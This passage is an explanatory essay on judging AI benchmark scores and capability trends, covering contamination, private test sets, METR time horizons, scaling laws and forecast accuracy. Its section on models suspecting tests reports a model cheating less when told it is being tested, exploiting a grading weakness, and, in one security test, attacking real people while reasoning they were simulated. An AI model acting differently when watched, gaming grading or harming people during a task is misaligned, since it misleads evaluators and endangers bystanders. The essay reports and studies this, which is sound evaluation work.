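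Such failures are usually partial when researchers move a classifier from one dataset to another. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros that Branwen discusses, a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from another collection, a large drop, but it had evidently learned something about cars. Later studies, mostly of neural networks, found smaller gaps, and the best models on the original data were usually the best on the new data too. Branwen adds that if dataset bias often made deployed systems useless, people would have better examples than a legend from the 1960s. That is weaker evidence, since companies have little reason to publicise their failures.

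A shortcut does harm only when it stops working. One skin cancer classifier was more likely to label a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists measure the growths that worry them. The shortcut might keep working in clinics where dermatologists do the same, but could fail on photographs patients take at home.

For a language model, the equivalent check is a second benchmark of the same skill, built by other people from other material. In autumn 2025 the best models passed about three-quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 23.3% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. The gap of about 50 points shows how wrong a reader would have been to take the first score as the share of all programming work that models could do. It doesn't measure overfitting, because the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were designed to be longer and harder.

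### What the remedies cost outsiders

A private test set keeps the questions out of training data, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and it prepared a holdout of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

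ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has puzzle sets with different degrees of secrecy. Anyone can download the public puzzles. The organisers test commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers. They reserve a fully private set for contest entries that run without internet access. The private set is better protected against leaks, but it excludes models that their owners won't hand over.

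Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding broken tasks. Because engineers could read the tasks and tests in SWE-bench Verified, they could discover that the benchmark rejected correct repairs. If its organisers had kept everything private, they would have had to find the flaws themselves.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones become saturated about as much as public ones do. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. This is weak evidence against private tests, because only four of the 60 were private. Saturation also differs from contamination, since models can reach the top of a private test by mastering the skill. Test size mattered more, with larger tests separating the best models better.

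Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing questions regularly or rotating hidden subsets. Old questions can then be published for outsiders to inspect. But scores from different months come from different tests, and the 11-point drop on the rebuilt ImageNet shows how hard it is to keep the difficulty constant. A fair comparison requires running the old models again on the new questions, which costs money and is impossible once a company has withdrawn a model.

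Limits on submissions address selection. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score, with no retractions. Outsiders could then count the attempts with almost no effort, and companies could no longer hide a bad result. But a limit works only where an organiser controls the test, because outsiders can't count how often a company has run a public benchmark on its own computers.

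### Gains that memory cannot explain

Contamination has raised some scores, but it can't explain most of the recent progress. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design or data work, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

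Of the 240 projects in the index, 230 are private and ten are public examples. Memorising all ten would add about 4 points to a model's score, even if they counted towards it. Developers may have trained their models on similar freelance work, but a model that gets better at new projects by practising on old ones has learned the skill.

An unsolved problem is an even cleaner test, because there is no answer to memorise. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof as correct. Choosing among many attempts matters less here than for a benchmark score, because it can't make an invalid proof valid.

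News coverage mostly leaves out failed attempts, so readers can't use the reported successes to estimate how reliably attempts succeed. Alpöge also guided the approach, so the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently in a safety test if it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this does not necessarily change what the model does. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found signs inside the model that this awareness had influenced a specific choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure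 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one added sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the older Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint about how to behave, whether or not the model already suspected a test.

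Across peralice's whole set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it did exploit a weakness in the grading of an ordinary programming task. The low average may therefore partly reflect how easily the model recognises traps.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that nothing is real can't fully explain this behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators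 to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A model can recognise a test from its setting without having seen any of the questions before, so writing new questions doesn't prevent it from behaving differently when tested. Estimating that difference requires running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, or comparing test results with records of the model's ordinary use.

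## Judging a trend in AI capabilities: fit to the past, score on the future

A trend in AI capabilities is a line fitted to a few past results and extended into the future. The best-known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

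### Why trend lines are easy to overfit

The METR trend covered six years but only 13 models, and those 13 points hold less information than 13 independent measurements would. Companies build each model on the methods of the one before, so one advance can raise several points in a row. METR also tested the models on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every horizon. Because that kind of error mostly shifts the whole line up or down, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

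The slope still depends on the analyst's choices. In the revised paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Using only the 2024 models gives 143 days, and switching to SWE-bench Verified gives about 70. Both are outside the interval because it accounts for random variation in the tasks and test runs, but not for the choice of start date or benchmark. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post announcing the paper, fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data makes the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier.

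The analyst also chooses the shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Someone who suspects a recent speed-up might instead use two exponentials that meet at a bend, which will always fit at least as well as one. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the analyst can use the extra parameter to fit the last point exactly.

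### Splitting by date

Random cross-validation is a poor test of a forecast. It might hold out a model from 2022 and predict its horizon from models released in 2021 and 2023. Almost any smooth curve will predict that value well, including curves that give wildly different predictions for 2027. A real forecaster has no later models to work from, so including them in the training data is a form of leakage.

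Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to the 2023–2025 models, using all but the shortest tasks, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. This suggests that the measurements are consistent, but because the check starts from the later models, it does not test whether anyone could have predicted the 2025 results from data up to 2022.

Cross-validation is useful for a different question, how well the horizons summarise the test results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used it to compare ways of estimating the horizons, without using release dates. They found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady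 progress.

To test a forecast, split the data by date:

1. Choose a cut-off date, a measure and a rule for which models count, such as every model that sets a record.
2. Fit the trend using only results available by that date. If there are several candidate curves, choose between them using earlier cut-offs.
3. Freeze the forecast, with a range as well as a central value, and record a simple rival forecast for comparison.
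4. Wait, then score both forecasts on the models that follow.
5. Move the cut-off forward, refit and repeat.

The result is an out-of-sample forecast, like Branwen's predictions of which Google products would close. An analyst can also apply the same steps retrospectively. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits METR's trend to models released before coding agents took off and compares it with later models. A retrospective test is weaker, though, because the analyst already knows which measures and curves turned out well.

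### METR's trend since March 2025

Suppose someone had frozen two forecasts in March 2025. The slower one uses METR's main estimate, a doubling every seven months. The faster one uses a doubling every four months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had already suggested a range of three to five months for progress since 2024, based on only six models, and four months is the middle of that range.

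In twelve months, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 hours, at the slower rate and to 2^(12/4), or 8 hours, at the faster one. The one-hour starting point is slightly high. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a later METR figure of about 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and starting from the original 50 minutes would lower every forecast by a sixth.

The table counts months from February 2025, when Anthropic released that model.

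| Model | Months later | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 7.3 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours |

The first two measurements appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) and *47* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the last from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises the last result as tasks of about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6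 months. The last row uses the date of METR's update. GPT-6 Astra came out somewhat earlier, so the forecasts for its release date would be a little lower.

The slower forecast was too low every time, and its error grew from less than half a doubling to more than two doublings. The faster forecast was close except for Opus 4.6, where it was too low by about 0.7 of a doubling. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) obscure this difference by giving four months as the rate in METR's original chart, so their readers would not learn that the original seven-month trend had fallen behind.

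METR also changed its method. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones and moved to a larger set. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, which according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. The corrected figure still has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that the task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, then added much longer tasks for the November update.

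The close match between 38 and 40 hours is therefore partly luck. Measurement error is less likely to explain the slower forecast's failure, because that forecast would be right only if the measured horizon were five times too long.

Moving the cut-off to November 2025 gives a second test. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours, the two rates predict 16 and 39 hours a year later, and the faster one is again much closer. Cotra published an advance forecast on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered that forecast too conservative.

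### Scaling laws as forecasts made before training

A developer can forecast some properties of a model before training it. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. Researchers fit the formula to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one. In a simple version, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power, so ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%.

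*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that the loss stayed close to an earlier curve of this kind as computing power increased another hundredfold. GPT-3 could also do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) took these results as evidence that neural networks would keep gaining more general abilities as developers made them larger. This claim went further than the formula, which predicts the loss but not which abilities will come with it.

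OpenAI ran a stricter test for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The forecast was accurate on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, and these predictions were good for all but the easiest group. But it published the forecasts together with the outcomes, so outsiders had to trust its account of when it made the forecasts.

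Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can still forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Loss does not capture what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. This gap matters for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable.

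The loss then began to fall quickly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

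OpenAI measured the loss on held-out code, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The bend has not passed a held-out test, because METR used the same few points to place it and to measure the slopes on either side. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, which might have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact, Mowshowitz reports, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

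Another possibility is that the drop is real but temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The next models will help show whether it does, because over six months the new slope implies a further fall of about 0.08, compared with about 0.01 for the old slope.

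### A new slope or one high point?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November.

One score above the trend line could be a measurement error, a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Suppose the new score is three points above the line. If it was an error, the next models' scores should fall back to the line. After a one-off jump, they should stay about three points above it. If growth has doubled to 28 points a year, they should be 6.5 points above it after three months and 17 after a year. The last two explanations differ by only 3.5 points at three months, which is too little to tell them apart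 with one or two models, but by 14 points at a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. That makes an error in one model's score less likely, but it gives almost no evidence about the trend's slope, because the two results came at nearly the same time.

Looking at each company separately also helps. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The data are sparse, but each company seems to have sped up only once. The trend in the industry's best results could then change slope twice just because the lead passed from one company to the other.

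EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration for Anthropic alone; the cause is uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. Fixing the selection in advance would prevent analysts from changing it after seeing the data.

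Whether a trend appears to speed up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, where models get five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a similar puzzle, in which the recent drop in OpenAI's loss did not show up as a break in Epoch's index or a similar index from METR. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

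A speed-up can also be real but temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that METR's faster trend might come from a new training method catching up with pretraining. If the catch-up ended soon, it would move the long-run line forward by less than a year. By November 2026, the measured horizon was about 16 months ahead of the seven-month line in the table, so the speed-up had lasted longer than this scenario assumed.

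### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicted AI surpassing the best human programmers in early 2027. One of the models behind it gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T months. So if the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour.

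*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, argued that this curve had little justification and matched METR's earlier data poorly, and that other curves could fit the same few points but give very different forecasts. In reply, the forecasters accepted some criticisms and revised their model, but still defended an accelerating curve. One argument for it is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

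Past data could not settle whether that argument was right, but results from 2025 could test it. In the discussion under tdo's post, one reader noted that the accelerating curve predicted a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of the year. This is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, and GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes at 80% in August. Opus 4.5 later reached 4.8 hours at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter, which would put Opus 4.5 at about an hour by that standard. Another reader pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

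The curve was therefore too steep for 2025, as titotal's criticism implied, but the seven-month trend was too shallow over the same period. The scenario's main prediction, about programmers in 2027, is not yet due.

### Distrust of a curve is no reason to expect slower progress

Showing that a steep curve is overfitted removes a reason to believe it, but doesn't show that progress will be slower, because the noise could have hidden a speed-up as easily as created one. In March 2025 a cautious analyst had good reason to doubt a four-month doubling time based on six models. The sensible response was a wider range, and METR gave a range of one to four doublings a year. An analyst who instead treated seven months as the safe assumption would have been relying on another, worse fitted curve.

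Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

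Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median predictions with results on several benchmarks. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their prediction was 20 points too low. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

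This record is a reason to check one's own forecasts for a tendency to guess low, but it does not justify always adding the same correction. Forecasters may have learned from their misses, and the correction would be wrong if progress slowed.

### Could a good forecast be luck?

We observe only one outcome, so a poor forecasting method may still get a good result. How much one success should count depends on how likely it was under the rival forecasts. Suppose the errors in each of the METR forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. From February to November 2025, the horizon grew from about one hour to 4.8. This outcome was about 1.6 times as likely under the four-month forecast as under the seven-month one, which is only weak evidence for the four-month forecast, even though it was almost exactly right.

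The following year's growth, from 4.8 hours to about 40, was about 2.4 times as likely under the four-month forecast as under the slower one. If the errors in the two periods were independent, the combined ratio is about 4 to 1, and someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the faster one about an 80% probability. However, the same advance in training may have caused the growth in both periods, so they probably count for less than two independent tests.

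The same applies to Todd's scores, since one unexpectedly fast year can make dozens of forecasts too low at once. A single lucky or unlucky period is less likely to explain the results of forecasts on different subjects over many years. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It is hard to tell how much skill this took without a stated probability for each prediction, because a forecaster can raise the hit rate by choosing safer predictions.
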